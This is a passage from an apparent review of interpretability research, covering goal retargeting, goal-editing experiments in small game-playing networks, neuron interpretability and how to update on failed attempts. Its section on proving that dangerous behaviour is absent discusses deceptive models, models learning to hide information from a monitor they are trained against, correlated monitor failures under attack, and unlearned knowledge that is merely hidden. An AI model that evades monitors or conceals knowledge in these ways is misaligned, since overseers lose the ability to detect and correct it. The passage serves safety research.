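A more ambitious proposal is to change a model's goal. John Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) calls this "retargeting the search". The proposal assumes that a capable model contains a general search process that can look for ways to reach any target it is given. It also assumes that the model's concepts roughly match human ones, an idea known as the natural abstraction hypothesis.

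Researchers would identify the model's concept for the goal they want, such as doing what the user intends. They would then find the model's search process and set its target to that concept. They would not have to explain how the search finds good plans, so the most complicated part of the model could remain a black box.

If this worked, it would solve the problem of a model pursuing a different goal from the one its designers meant to train, but it would not help them choose the right goal. Wentworth did not consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous, and expected that researchers would have to reset the target repeatedly during training.

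*The Pointer Resolution Problem* objects that a model's concepts may be too fuzzy to serve as targets, even if a weak version of the natural abstraction hypothesis is true. For example, a model's concept of what users want could be good enough for predicting text but unclear in the unusual situations that a powerful planner might bring about.

Another objection is that the goal and the search may not be separable. One commenter on Wentworth's post pointed out that a model might compare only ten plans, so that most of the work is in producing those ten. Another gave the example of the chess program Stockfish. Its search is general, but much of its strength comes from ways of judging positions that are useful only for winning. If someone changed its goal to having as many pawns as possible, most of this knowledge would be useless.

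Wentworth replied that some shortcuts depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance to the destination is a useful guide wherever the destination is. Searches also call themselves to solve smaller problems, and only the outermost call would need a new target. The first commenter accepted that a model could work this way but still expected real models to rely more on habits specific to their training. They disagree about whether the goal passes through a narrow interface or is spread through the planner.

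The same commenter noted that retargeting requires a more complete understanding than some other alignment methods. In a debate between two AI systems, for example, one system could use even a single suspicious neuron as evidence against the other. Retargeting doesn't work at all until researchers have found both the search process and the concept.

Experiments on small game-playing networks give some idea of how narrow the interface is. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network with 3.5 million parameters that had learned to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner.

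About halfway through, the network has 128 grids of activations, each 16 by 16. Mini and colleagues found 11 grids that seemed to track the cheese. They tested this by replacing the activations in those grids with activations from another maze. The network's most likely move at a key junction changed 40% of the time when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and 11% of the time when it was in the same place.

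They then set a single activation, out of 32,768, to a high value at a location of their choice. The network often headed there as if it had seen cheese. To measure this they used the average probability of each correct step,

(p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(1/n)

where pᵢ is the probability of taking the ith step on the direct path to the chosen square. Averaged over all the squares of small mazes, this was 0.647 when they edited one grid and 0.695 when they edited all 11. On a ten-step path, 0.695 per step gives only about a 3% chance of taking the direct route without a single wrong move, though the network could still get there by a longer one.

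Moving the cheese itself redirected the network more effectively than any of the edits, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese. The experiment shows that researchers can partly redirect a network by editing a goal representation, but the representations they missed continue to steer it towards the old goal. It also isn't clear that this network searches at all.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network for which there is better evidence of search. The network plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The researchers used linear probes to read the network's plan from its activations, including which way it would push a box from each square. The plans seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and they improved when the network had extra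 time before its first move.

To test whether the network follows these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short solution and a longer one. They added the probe's "never" direction at squares on the short route, and a direction pointing along the longer route at its start. An edit counted as a success only if the network then solved the level by the longer route:

| Layer edited | Player's route changed | Same, with random directions | Box's route changed | Same, with random directions |
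|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The 200 levels of each type were rotations and reflections of only 25 designs, and the results for random directions varied enormously between trials. Even so, the edits to the player's route worked very reliably. They changed the network's plan but not its goal, which was still to put every box on a target. Wentworth's proposal requires changing the goal, which this study did not do.

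Information about a goal may also spread to other parts of a model before researchers edit it. *Editing the Goal* (2026) describes a test for this in π0.5, a model that controls robots. Researchers change the activations for the goal word in an instruction without changing the text. They then extend the edit to the activations for the rest of the instruction, and finally to those for the camera images. If only the wider edits redirect the robot, information about the goal had already spread to other tokens.

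### Showing that something dangerous is absent

A single clear example can establish that a model deceives people, but to show that it never does, researchers would have to rule out every route by which deception could occur, on every input the model might receive. They would therefore need to know what a black-boxed component could output, not just what it usually outputs, which is often enough for the other tasks. Proofs that limit a component's possible outputs exist only for very small models.

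One unexamined route is enough to defeat the claim. Boxo and colleagues looked for such routes by training a probe for deception, removing the direction it used from the activations, and repeating the process with a new probe. The number of directions they found ranged from 20 in a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters to nearly 100 in each of two larger models. The models may not use all of these directions, and some may only reflect features that tend to accompany deception. But a researcher who found one direction and confirmed that it was inactive would have learned little about the rest.

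Further training can also change what a closed component does. When Anthropic repeated the steering experiment on an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, misaligned actions increased considerably more than in the final model, and with some vectors exceeded the rate for Claude Sonnet 4. Further training could also have made the final model worse, so a test result applies only to the version that researchers tested. Training a model to score well on a monitor is especially risky, because it can teach the model to carry the same information in a form that the monitor doesn't detect.

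A model can seem to have forgotten dangerous knowledge that it still has. Shone and Dunlap examined publicly available models that had been made to "unlearn" hazardous information about cybersecurity. The models answered fewer questions correctly, but most of the methods appeared to have hidden the knowledge instead of removing it, so anyone who tested only the answers would have concluded that it was gone.

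Nanda has written that interpretability could demonstrate misalignment but that "failure to do so tells us little", in a passage that Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes. How little depends on the test. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden flaw, and that an audit detects 80% of such flaws and raises a false alarm for 5% of sound models. If the audit finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to

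(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 2.3%

If the audit detects 20% of flaws, the chance falls only to 8.6%. Researchers usually estimate the detection rate from flaws they planted themselves, so they can't be sure which calculation applies to flaws they didn't plant.

The usual reply is that no single check has to be reliable, because several imperfect ones can still reduce the risk. This is true if they tend to fail in different cases. Suppose two monitors each miss 20% of harmful responses. The share that both miss is

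0.2 × 0.2 + ρ · 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.04 + 0.16ρ

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. If the misses are independent, only 4% get past both monitors. With a correlation of 0.5 it is 12%, and with perfect correlation it is 20%, so the second monitor adds nothing.

Two probes trained on the same examples and the same layer are likely to miss the same cases. A probe and a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning should have fewer weaknesses in common, since the probe may still work when the model doesn't write its reasoning down. But attackers look for inputs that get past all the defences at once, so failures are more strongly correlated under attack than on ordinary traffic.

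Kramár and colleagues combined a probe with a language model that judged only the cases where the probe was uncertain. Passing about 8% of cases to the language model gave a lower error rate than either method alone, though the margins of error were wide. This arrangement mainly saves money. If the probe confidently classifies a harmful request as harmless, the request never reaches the language model. A second check protects against confident mistakes only if it also examines cases the first check cleared.

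Nanda does not expect any current line of research to provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence, but thinks interpretability is worth funding because it is useful for the systems that come before it. On that view, a clean audit is a reason to lower the estimated risk somewhat, as long as nobody uses it to justify dropping the other safeguards.

| Task | What researchers must explain | What may stay closed | Typical failure |
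|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a variable | Which activations carry it on the inputs that will occur | How the model computes it | The readout fails on unfamiliar or hostile inputs |
| Changing a variable | Which direction later layers use, and what else it affects | How the model computes it | The direction has no effect, or changes something else as well |
| Finding the cause of a known problem | The path from the cause to the behaviour | Components that played no part in it | Investigators stop at one of several causes |
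| Redirecting a goal | Every place where the model represents the goal | How it finds plans | The old goal survives elsewhere, or the planner works only for that goal |
| Showing that something is absent | Every route by which it could occur | Only components with proven limits on their output | One unexamined route |

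## Returning to a component that resisted explanation

Researchers who treat a component as a black box because they can't explain it may want to return to it when conditions change. MLP layers are an obvious candidate. After a Google DeepMind team gave up on five of them in 2023, much of the field moved from studying neurons to studying learned features, such as those from sparse autoencoders. In October and November 2026, researchers at Goodfire and in Anthropic's fellowship programme argued that neurons are far easier to understand than most people had thought. One of their studies directly addresses the 2023 finding that models spread facts over many neurons.

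Many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated inputs, a property researchers call polysemanticity. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that polysemanticity is an observation and superposition is only one possible explanation for it. A researcher can therefore accept that neurons are polysemantic and still doubt that networks pack unrelated features together.

### Neurons with one main job

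Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and about 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

The idea of a pole comes from the way neurons work in recent models. In Qwen3, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers:

a(x) = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

Here x is the vector that enters the layer, and g and u are two lists of weights. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero, so the first factor acts as a gate. When the gate is open, the second factor can still be positive or negative. A neuron may therefore be strongly positive on one kind of text and strongly negative on another, and these are its two poles. The layer adds a(x)·w to the residual stream, where w is a fixed vector, so the two poles change the input to later layers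 in opposite directions.

Counting each pole separately makes the standard easier to meet. A neuron whose activation was positive for sailing and negative for tax law would count as two poles, each with one function.

In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. This can't be compared directly with the later 90% figure, because the model, the tools, the unit of counting and the standard all changed. Cammarata also says the share counted as interpretable depends on how many weak activations one includes. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. It also seemed to have some unrelated functions, until closer inspection showed that it was often detecting that "boat" would come next. The tool had missed this because it only used the preceding text.

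*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* describes the underlying problem, which is that researchers use different tests for whether a neuron has a single meaning. The neuron may have to fire on a coherent set of inputs, detect one concept reliably, fit a short description, play one causal role or resist being split further. The same neuron can pass one test and fail another, so "one main job" needs a definition before anyone can check the 90%.

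Cammarata's alternative to superposition is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect related things during training. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call the combination arbitrary. Under superposition, a researcher can learn almost nothing from which things share a neuron, but if Cammarata's account is right, there is usually a connection to find.

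The best evidence comes from image models. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1. Cammarata retrained the model with later architectural improvements, keeping the same size and data, and found 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also mostly interpretable. The smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, rather than neurons that mixed unrelated things. This counts against superposition, which predicts that neurons in smaller networks will mix more unrelated things.

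Neurons may still be a poor basis for explaining some networks. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an image model from 2012, explanations based on principal components (the main directions along which the activations vary) were more complete and easier to interpret than those based on neurons. AlexNet is older than InceptionV1, so the result is compatible with Cammarata's account of modern networks, but researchers still have to check each model they want to explain.

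In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) reaches a similar view of neurons, mainly by theoretical argument. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not in the neurons, because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference and the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. If this is right, the neurons inside an MLP layer may be easier to read than the vectors that go in and come out, which partly reverses the usual picture of a black box.

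### How many neurons a prediction needs

Even perfectly readable neurons would be of limited use if every prediction depended on all of them. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons give explanations about as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects.

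In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, which Cammarata co-wrote, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied predictions in general in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. For each token in each layer, they kept the 320 most strongly activated of the chosen experts' 4,096 neurons and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the loss by 2.9%.

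If the original loss was 2.0, a rise of 2.9% would increase perplexity by about 6%. That is a modest average increase, but an average can hide the loss of a particular ability, as it did when Merullo and colleagues deleted weights from OLMo-2. The neuron experiment is less damaging in one respect. The neurons are chosen again for each token, so a neuron that fires strongly for one rare name stays in place when that name appears.

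Tigges and colleagues also traced what drives each neuron and what uses its output, then grouped the occasions on which it fires into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, and the researchers tested these descriptions in several ways:

- A judge model used the description to distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy.
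- A model used the description to simulate the neuron token by token where its activation was high. Putting the simulated values into the network recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron. If removal raised the loss by 0.10 and the best possible substitute could undo 0.08 of that, the description would undo about 0.058.
- A model used the description to write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

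The first test is fairly easy to pass. The description "Colorado" will separate texts about Colorado from random ones even if the neuron also fires for Utah. The second is harder because a wrong description would supply wrong values to the rest of the network. The third shows that a description can predict the neuron's response to new text, but only to text that fits the description, so it can't reveal unexpected inputs that also activate the neuron.

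All these figures come from one model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity measurement on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. The study held the rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep:

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
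| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The share of neurons needed fell as model size increased in all four families. In Gemma 3 it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed grew about 20-fold (36 × 21.5/37.9). At one second per label, a person would take about 80 hours to read the labels of the neurons needed for a single token in the largest Gemma model.

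This matters a great deal for explaining everything a model does, but much less for answering a narrow question. Arora and colleagues needed only about 100 neurons for one grammatical behaviour, whereas the 286,000 have to preserve nearly all of the model's predictions.

inneratom-ai also questions the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept. Their model has a shared expert that processes every token, and they left it untouched. Counting its neurons, the model keeps about 18% of those that are active. If one ranks all of them together, it needs 12% to stay within the same loss. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens before the neurons saw them. inneratom-ai has not tested whether this applies to the model Goodfire used.

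The post invited Goodfire to respond, and had no comments when it first appeared. It measures how many neurons matter but does not test whether people can understand them. inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to test Cammarata's 90% figure.

### Reading what a neuron writes

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) discusses three reasons researchers gave up on neurons: single neurons fire on unrelated inputs, representations seem to change from layer to layer, and facts seem to be spread over many neurons. The last reason draws partly on the athlete study.

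Shone and Dunlap look at what a neuron adds to the residual stream, whereas earlier work mostly described neurons by the text that makes them fire. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector w, so a researcher who can interpret w knows what the neuron contributes whenever it fires, apart from the strength and sign.

To interpret w, they use the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced. They multiply w by J, the lens's matrix for the neuron's layer. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* sets out the remaining steps, which are to apply the model's final normalisation and then its output matrix:

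token scores = W_out · norm(J · w)

If "Chicago" and "Illinois" score highest, the neuron typically makes the model more likely to output those words, either next or later in the text.

Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John. The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds −w. Someone who read w without checking the sign would have got the contribution backwards.

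How we interpret this neuron also depends heavily on whether we judge it by its inputs or its output. Its inputs mix hacking with the Bible, but its output has one simple role. The two Johns share only a name, so the neuron seems to promote a word rather than an idea about a person. Despite its simple output, it would make a poor detector of requests for hacking tools. In their companion piece, Shone and Dunlap treat neurons as "context-gated steering vectors", which fits this example well because the output vector is fixed and the context determines when it is applied.

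To measure how common real mixtures are, Shone and Dunlap sampled cases and checked whether a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This happened in about 1% of cases or fewer. If a neuron's fixed vector w combined two unrelated concepts, the neuron would add both to the residual stream whenever it fired, and later layers would have to handle the unwanted one. The result suggests that models mostly avoid this.

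If the 1% rate applied to the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma model needs for a token, nearly 3,000 contributions would still be mixed. This is only a rough indication, because the two studies used different models and sampled differently.

To test the second objection, Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers. If every layer used its own coordinates, a vector that meant "John" in one layer would mean something else in another. They found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which makes it much easier to compare neurons and add up their contributions along a path.

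The lens has weaknesses that matter for a return to the athletes. Elie's *J-space, open models*, a set of largely AI-run experiments, stresses that the lens is an average over a body of text, so changing the text changes the readings. Elie also found that the lens vectors for 4,096 common words spanned only 200 to 600 effective directions in a layer, because related words point the same way. A reading of "Chicago" may therefore mean something closer to "American cities".

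The lookup for athletes also happens in early layers, where a neuron's effect passes through much more of the network before it reaches the output. Anthropic's improved version of the lens includes a correction that another group developed to make early-layer readings more faithful. Neuron 2760, by contrast, is near the end of a 32-layer model, where vectors are easiest to read as words.

### Tracing a fact through its neurons

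Shone and Dunlap agree that models spread facts over many neurons. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many of them. But they dispute that this makes the fact unreadable, since the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to it. They describe recall as following several interpretable paths.

Both can be true, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model scores "basketball" six points above "baseball" for Michael Jordan, and twelve neurons each contribute half a point of that lead. Some add "basketball" directly, while others add "NBA", "Chicago" or "dunk", which later layers turn into support for basketball. Removing any one neuron still leaves a lead of 5.5 points, so a researcher looking for the neuron that stores the fact would find that none seems to matter. Reading all twelve would reveal a sensible collection of associations.

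This extends what Chughtai and colleagues found for attention heads, where several contributions add up and few could determine the answer alone. It also explains how a model could store more facts than it has neurons without giving any neuron several unrelated meanings. Twenty yes-or-no properties can in principle distinguish about a million people, so neurons for cities, teams and decades could help store a huge number of facts.

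But relatedness is a loose standard. On a prompt about a basketball player, many of the active neurons will be related to sport, including ones that play no part in recalling this fact. The finding is most informative if the neurons that change the answer are more closely related to it than equally active neurons that don't change it.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* explains why such comparisons are necessary. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. They found apparent responses to social emotions because they had not corrected for the number of tests. The paper reports that interpretability methods can also produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, and it recommends testing each explanation against an explicit alternative. For the fact traces, one alternative is that the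 neurons only reflect the topic of the prompt.

### Whether the results hold for unusual text

Another objection concerns the text on which researchers study neurons. testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that people wanted interpretability largely to anticipate surprising behaviour, but an explanation that works on familiar text may be no more informative than reading the prompt. testingthewaters suggests trying the neuron methods on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts, strange tokens known to disrupt models, and puzzles whose rules the model has to learn from the prompt.

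This objection to the Goodfire studies applies to any specification drawn from observed activations. Tigges and colleagues generated new text to activate neurons, so their results don't depend entirely on a fixed corpus, but that text was still chosen to fit a description. A jailbreak might activate a neuron with text that the neuron's description doesn't cover, or combine many weak activations that the researchers ignored. In circuit tracing, the scrambled request for a password-searching macro had already shown how badly a readable approximation can do on odd inputs.

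Neurons do have an advantage over transcoders on unusual text, because they make up the MLP layer itself and their contributions always add up to its exact output. A transcoder can fail to reproduce that output, and whatever it misses goes into an error node. If an unusual prompt activates a neuron in an unexpected way, the researcher's description of the neuron is wrong, but the activation is still visible.

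### What has been opened

For a single MLP layer, the support for an answer such as "basketball" is approximately

support = Σᵢ aᵢ(x) · rᵢ

where rᵢ is how strongly neuron i's output vector promotes "basketball", and aᵢ(x) is the neuron's activation on the prompt. Researchers can now interpret many of the rᵢ. They obtain the aᵢ(x) by running the model and recording them.

A full mechanism would also derive the activations, showing from the weights why the tokens "Michael" and "Jordan" open the gates of the basketball neurons while "Michael" and "Duncan" do not. The DeepMind team could not explain this part. They could already read the sport from the layers' output, and neurons that add "NBA" or "Chicago" may be further results of the lookup, not steps in it. The new findings therefore don't refute the team's argument that pure memorisation has no meaningful intermediate steps.

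The descriptions that Tigges and colleagues tested supply part of the missing half, since they predict when a neuron will fire. But they do so by summarising its past behaviour, so a description such as "fires on Chicago athletes" specifies a very small black box. Replacing one five-layer box with tens of thousands of single-neuron boxes is real progress, because each has a simpler description and researchers can see which ones a given answer uses, but it doesn't explain how the model recognises a name.

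Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, provide a case in which the rule is known. They build an MLP that stores a chosen list of facts, with no training at all. Each fact links a key vector k, such as "France", to a value vector v, such as "Paris". The MLP has the form

MLP(x) = B · φ(x)

where φ is a layer of gated neurons with random input weights and B is a matrix calculated from the facts. The MLP counts as storing a fact if its output for the key has a higher dot product with the right value than with any other.

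In the simplest kind of Hebbian memory, B is the sum of v·φ(k)ᵀ over all the facts. The output for a query q is then

MLP(q) = Σ (φ(k) · φ(q)) · v

so each stored value gets a weight equal to the similarity between its key and the query. If the query is "France", the weight on "Paris" might be 1 and the weights on other capitals might be small numbers of either sign that mostly cancel. Anyone with the formula can work out the answer, predict which facts will interfere, and change an entry without retraining.

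The neurons in this network should be almost impossible to interpret individually, because their input weights are random and each output vector combines the values of many facts. Llama, by contrast, seems to have neurons that people can often interpret but no known rule for getting from a name to its activations. Interpretable neurons and a known mechanism can therefore each exist without the other. Garcia and colleagues call their approach "constructive, rather than mechanistic", and it doesn't show that trained models store facts the same way.

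The most direct test of the new methods is to apply them to the athlete circuit itself, because results from Llama or Qwen may not carry over to Pythia, whose neurons have no gates and can't become strongly negative. The test would start by reading what the neurons in MLP layers 2 to 6 write for each of the 1,500 athletes. The 2023 team mostly scored neurons by their effect on the choice between three sports, so it could have missed a neuron that added a city or a team.

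The second half would be to predict from the weights which neurons an unfamiliar name will activate. Invented combinations such as "Michael Duncan" would be especially useful, because few basketball neurons should respond if the model recognises whole names, but many should if it mainly adds up associations from each part. An explanation that predicted these responses before anyone ran the model would explain the component in the sense the DeepMind team wanted.

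### When another attempt is worthwhile

A better tool justifies a second attempt if it addresses the reason the first one failed. The J-lens helps with neurons whose contributions were hard to interpret, but it doesn't directly help with the scrambling of names in the early layers. Research agents also strengthen the case for trying again, because they can now write and test more neuron descriptions than a small team could have managed by hand. If the first attempt failed because of the tools available in 2023, it is weaker evidence that attempts elsewhere will fail.

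Sometimes an idea is enough to explain a component that resisted earlier attempts, as with the integral that explained the MLP layer for modular addition. A specific new hypothesis about how a component works can therefore be a good reason to return to it, particularly if a small experiment could rule the hypothesis out.

Researchers may also return to a component because their question has changed. A table of athletes and their sports is enough to predict Pythia's answers, but a table of answers can't confirm that a model has lost a piece of dangerous knowledge. To confirm that, researchers have to look inside the layers that store facts, as Shone and Dunlap did with their "unlearned" models.

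The strongest reason to return to a component treated as a black box is evidence that it contains the step researchers are trying to explain, as the frozen attention patterns did when Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question. Researchers also have reason to return if the component's specification fails on inputs it should cover, or if removing the component has effects that the explanation didn't predict.

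The tools for studying early MLP layers have improved a good deal, but there is still little evidence that these layers do anything beyond recall. A new attempt to explain them is therefore most attractive to researchers who want to edit or remove facts. Those who only need to know what a model does with the facts can reasonably treat the layers as black boxes, provided they keep testing the specification on names and prompts it has not yet covered.

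## How much a failure on one task says about others

Google DeepMind's team gave up on explaining the early MLP layers in 2023. It warned that a failure on any task should make researchers more pessimistic about every future one, but said that this failure had not made the team much more pessimistic about the field's relevance to alignment. Both statements can be right only if a failure counts more heavily against some goals than others.

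### A worked example

Suppose researchers don't know how good their tools are, and give equal weight to three invented hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Chance of success on a rule-like task | Chance of success on a lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Strong everywhere | 60% | 60% |
| Strong on rules only | 60% | 10% |
| Weak everywhere | 10% | 10% |

Before they try anything, their expected chance of success on a lookup is (0.6 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3, or about 27%. On a rule-like task it is (0.6 + 0.6 + 0.1)/3, or about 43%.

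They then attempt one lookup and fail. The chance of this was 40% if the tools are strong everywhere and 90% under either of the other hypotheses. Since the three started out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(strong everywhere | failure) = 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.9 + 0.9) ≈ 0.18

Each of the other hypotheses rises to 0.9/2.2, or about 0.41. The new expectations are

lookup: 0.18 × 0.6 + 0.41 × 0.1 + 0.41 × 0.1 ≈ 0.19

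rule-like task: 0.18 × 0.6 + 0.41 × 0.6 + 0.41 × 0.1 ≈ 0.40

After a failed lookup, expected success falls from 27% to 19% on another lookup, but only from 43% to 40% on a rule-like task. However many lookups fail, expected success on rule-like tasks never falls below 35%, because failed lookups can't distinguish "strong on rules only" from "weak everywhere", which predict them equally well. A single failure on a rule-like task would lower it to 34%.

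More generally, let p be the chance of success on the task that failed and q the chance on a future task. Both vary from one hypothesis to another, and

expected q after the failure = E[q] − Cov(p, q) / (1 − E[p])

The covariance is positive if the hypotheses that make success on one task more likely also tend to make success on the other more likely. The 2023 warning is therefore correct for any two such tasks, which probably includes most pairs, because researchers bring the same skills and tools to them. But if researchers believed that their tools suited either lookups or rules but not both, a failure on lookups should make them more confident of success on rules.

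The example also shows how the team's two statements are compatible. Suppose an ambitious project must explain five more lookups, while a modest one must explain at least one of five rule-like tasks. If the attempts are independent under each hypothesis, one failed lookup cuts the ambitious project's chance of success from 2.6% to 1.4%, but the modest project's only from 80% to 75%.

### What makes the update larger or smaller

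How much a failure on one task implies about others depends mainly on whether they share its cause. The DeepMind team gave two possible causes. One was that memorised facts follow no general rule, which would also apply to other lookups but not to arithmetic or grammar. The other was that nearly all successful studies had relied on circuits with only a few important components, and nobody knew how to handle a computation spread over many. That problem could also affect rule-like tasks.

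A failure is weaker evidence when less effort went into the attempt. Suppose a two-day attempt has a quarter of a full attempt's chance of success under every hypothesis. Its failure would only lower the expected chance of success for a full attempt on another lookup from 27% to 25%. The athlete study took months, so its failure deserves more weight.

An earlier failure is weaker evidence about the next lookup when a new tool is available. If there is an even chance that the tool makes the failure irrelevant, expected success on that lookup is about 23%, halfway between 19% (if the failure still counts) and 27% (if it doesn't).

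Researchers also learn less from a failure they expected. The DeepMind team deliberately chose a circuit that it thought would be spread over many neurons, and in hindsight did not find the failure very surprising. If the team had started with weights of 10%, 60% and 30% on the three hypotheses, in the order of the table, the failure would have lowered expected success on rule-like tasks only from 45% to 44%.

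Finally, published results overrepresent successes. If 20 of 100 attempts succeed, and all 20 successes but only 8 of the 80 failures are published, readers see a success rate of 71% instead of 20%. The DeepMind team's own unpublished experiments on small networks are an example of work missing from the literature. Anyone who bases their initial estimate on published results is therefore likely to be too optimistic, and should lower it even before hearing of a new failure.

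### What a failure can show

A failed attempt can support quite different conclusions, with different consequences for other tasks:

| Conclusion | Evidence that would support it | Consequence for other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The component has no readable mechanism | A reason to think that the task has no structure, and failures with several unrelated methods | Lower hopes for components that do the same kind of job |
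| Present tools cannot find the mechanism | The same tools fail on a network whose mechanism is known | Lower hopes wherever researchers depend on those tools, until better ones exist |
| The task did not need the mechanism | Researchers complete the task without explaining the component | None for whether anyone could explain the component |

The DeepMind team argued for the first and third conclusions but could not rule out the second. Canary strings are an extreme case of the first. They are random-looking strings that people insert in a dataset so they can later tell whether a model trained on it. Some models can reproduce these strings, and a random string contains no rule for an explanation to recover.

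However, even a lookup may have structure that differs from fact to fact. A commenter on the athlete study gave the example of learning base64, a way of encoding data as text, in which "VA==" stands for "T". A person might remember this because the two together suggest "VAT", or value added tax. If models use such coincidences, each fact could have its own readable mechanism, and explaining one would be little help in explaining the next.

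Researchers could more often test their tools on networks they already understand, such as the MLPs that Garcia and colleagues built to store facts by a known formula. A tool's failure to find a mechanism in Pythia is weak evidence that none exists if the tool also can't recover the formula from one of these MLPs, and stronger evidence if it can.

### Whether explanations carry over

How much a failure on one task should change our expectations about others also depends on how much the tasks have in common inside the model. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick's *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) provides encouraging evidence that tasks share components. It compares two tasks in GPT-2 Medium: choosing the right name, and giving the colour of one object from a list. About 78% of the attention heads in the two circuits overlapped. The model did poorly on the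 colour task, apparently because some heads that suppress wrong answers in the name task did not do so here. Making four middle-layer heads behave as they do in the name task raised accuracy on the colour task from 49.6% to 93.7%.

An explanation of how a model does one task thus helped researchers fix its failures on another. But both tasks involve picking one item from a short list in the prompt, so the result doesn't show that an explanation would carry over to a task like recalling a fact.

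*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum et al., 2023), a Google DeepMind study of how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions, reports more mixed results. Methods developed on small models still located the attention heads and MLP layers that mattered. The researchers found that the heads that pick out the correct letter partly track an option's place in the list, but this explained only part of the behaviour when the usual letters were replaced with random ones.

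*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) cites the study as evidence against the field because it took months of intensive work and a slight change of format weakened the explanation. Both points are fair, but the study also found that the methods for locating components worked on a model more than 500 times the size of GPT-2 small, so finding the right components carried over better than explaining them.

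Recent work suggests the same on a finer scale. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, trace a separate circuit for each prompt, using only one run of the model. They start by splitting a head's attention score into independent channels:

score = Σₖ σₖ · (x_q · uₖ) · (vₖ · x_k)

Here x_q and x_k are the same two residual stream vectors as in QK attribution. Each pair of directions uₖ and vₖ forms a channel of strength σₖ. A "signal" is what one earlier component writes along one of these directions. The method removes the most important signals one by one until the attention weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals explain why the head attended to that position. The method then repeats this for the components that wrote them.

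Franco and colleagues applied this to the name task in three models. GPT-2's circuit depended heavily on the order of the names, whereas Pythia-160M's was more sensitive to small changes in wording. Across four languages, the models reused components, but the signals between those components were often specific to one language. Related languages had more similar circuits.

Knowing that an attention head matters on one prompt is a good guide to where to look on another, but a poorer guide to what the head responds to. This limits what we can infer from a success as well as from a failure. It also makes it less clear what counts as "the same task", because two sentences that differ only in the order of the names may need different explanations.

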